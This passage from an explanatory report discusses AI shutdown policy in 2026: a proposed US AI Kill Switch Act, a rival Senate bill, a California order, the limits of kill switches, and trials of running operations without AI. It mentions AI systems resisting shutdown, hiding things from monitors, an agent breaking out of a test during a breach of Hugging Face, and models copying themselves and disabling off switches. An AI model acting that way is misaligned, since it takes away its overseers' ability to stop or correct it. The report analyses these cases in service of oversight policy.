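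Some users don't regard another model as a substitute. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI first removed in August 2025. People had built habits and expectations around that model, and these didn't necessarily carry over to a replacement that could do the same tasks. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) found that outright withdrawal was the most common kind of disruption among the AI companion services it studied. Human staff can't replace someone's companion the way they can take over order processing from an agent.

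### Shutdown by law

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the US government a more explicit power to switch off AI. The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) provides for the following:

| | Terms of the bill |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if developing it took over $100 million of computing |
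| Their duties | Keep the ability to stop the system and cut off users, and report incidents within 15 days |
| Triggers | Outside testing, the AI resists a shutdown, hides something from its monitors, pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, or through unintended behaviour causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
| Who decides | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of US national intelligence |
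| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |
| Appeals | The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime, and can go to court within 60 days |

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

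The draft bill is dated 13 July, so its sponsors had probably settled most of it before they knew about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 21 July. News reports still often present the bill as a response to the breach. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses both the breach and the problem with Anthropic's models in June, when officials had to use an export law "awkwardly".

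The bill doesn't clearly cover either case. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a structured test with an unreleased model, while the bill concerns incidents outside testing and systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer might argue that an agent that has broken out is no longer in a test. The June case also fits poorly, because the bill's list of triggers doesn't include researchers finding a way around a model's safeguards.

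The government would also be slow to act. It could use its power only after the Secretary has determined that an incident has occurred, and companies have up to 15 days to report one. An agent draining bank accounts would finish long before then. The duty to keep a working switch therefore seems more useful than the power to order its use, because the company's staff are the only people likely to act in time.

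A competing Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the companies, as Stan reports. Kennedy asked the Senate in September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Rand Paul refused, according to Touchberry (2026) in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. His objection doesn't show how a normal vote would go.

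California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works. Regular checks are sensible. OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days after the order, and a test might have exposed the fault beforehand.

### Would a kill switch work?

Critics point out that large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control. The June suspension suggests that this is manageable when people reach a model through the company's own service or its partners. GitHub (2026) announced that it had suspended Fable across its Copilot products on the same day as the order. But Anthropic only had to block access to a model that wasn't resisting. Semafor notes that advanced models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable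 an off switch, and blocking customers' access wouldn't stop a hidden copy.

The objection about released weights is stronger. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and ordering the developer to recall the model won't stop them. The bill applies to companies that provide AI through a hosted or similar service. Under the bill, the Secretary is to consider how developers release weights when updating the definitions. But a new definition can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the decision that matters for these models is whether to release them.

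Other critics fear that the Trump administration, which would have this power, could use shutdown orders as a political weapon. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The right to appeal offers limited protection, because a company could lose a week of business before the Secretary had to respond.

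A sudden stop can also harm the people who rely on a system, and the bill is least complete in addressing this harm. It directs the Secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether dependent operations could move to a backup or an earlier version. After a shutdown order, the company must notify users as far as practicable. But the bill does not require a hospital or a wholesaler to have a backup.

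### Practising without AI

Some people concerned with AI safety propose that organisations prove they can manage without AI by running a plant or service without it for a set period, such as 72 hours. An organisation running a chemical plant would decide beforehand who may switch the AI off and when, and how quickly operators should stabilise the process by hand, perhaps within 30 minutes. The plant's independent emergency shutdown equipment would stay on throughout. Afterwards, the AI would at first only give advice, and would regain control later.

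The evidence for such trials is mostly indirect. Doctors' detection of growths fell after they became used to AI, which suggests that people can lose skill without noticing, and a trial could reveal the loss. Bainbridge's argument implies that the practice itself would help. But neither shows that organisations that hold these trials cope better in a real failure, or that 72 hours is the right length.

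A trial can also go well by luck. If a serious surprise happens about once a month, a 72-hour trial has only about a 10% chance of including one. Staff know the trial is coming and that they can switch the AI back on, so organisers should add faults of their own. The crew of Air France 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed, but without the confusing messages that came with the real failure.

Trials can also cause harm. If an AI system helps doctors find growths, turning it off for three days could leave some patients' growths undetected. A hospital could reduce that risk by running the AI in the background, hiding its results until the doctor has finished, and then showing her anything she missed. The wholesaler could start by switching off the agent for a tenth of its orders on a quiet day. If four clerks and the simple program fell behind even then, it would know that it couldn't yet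 do the same for all 2,400.
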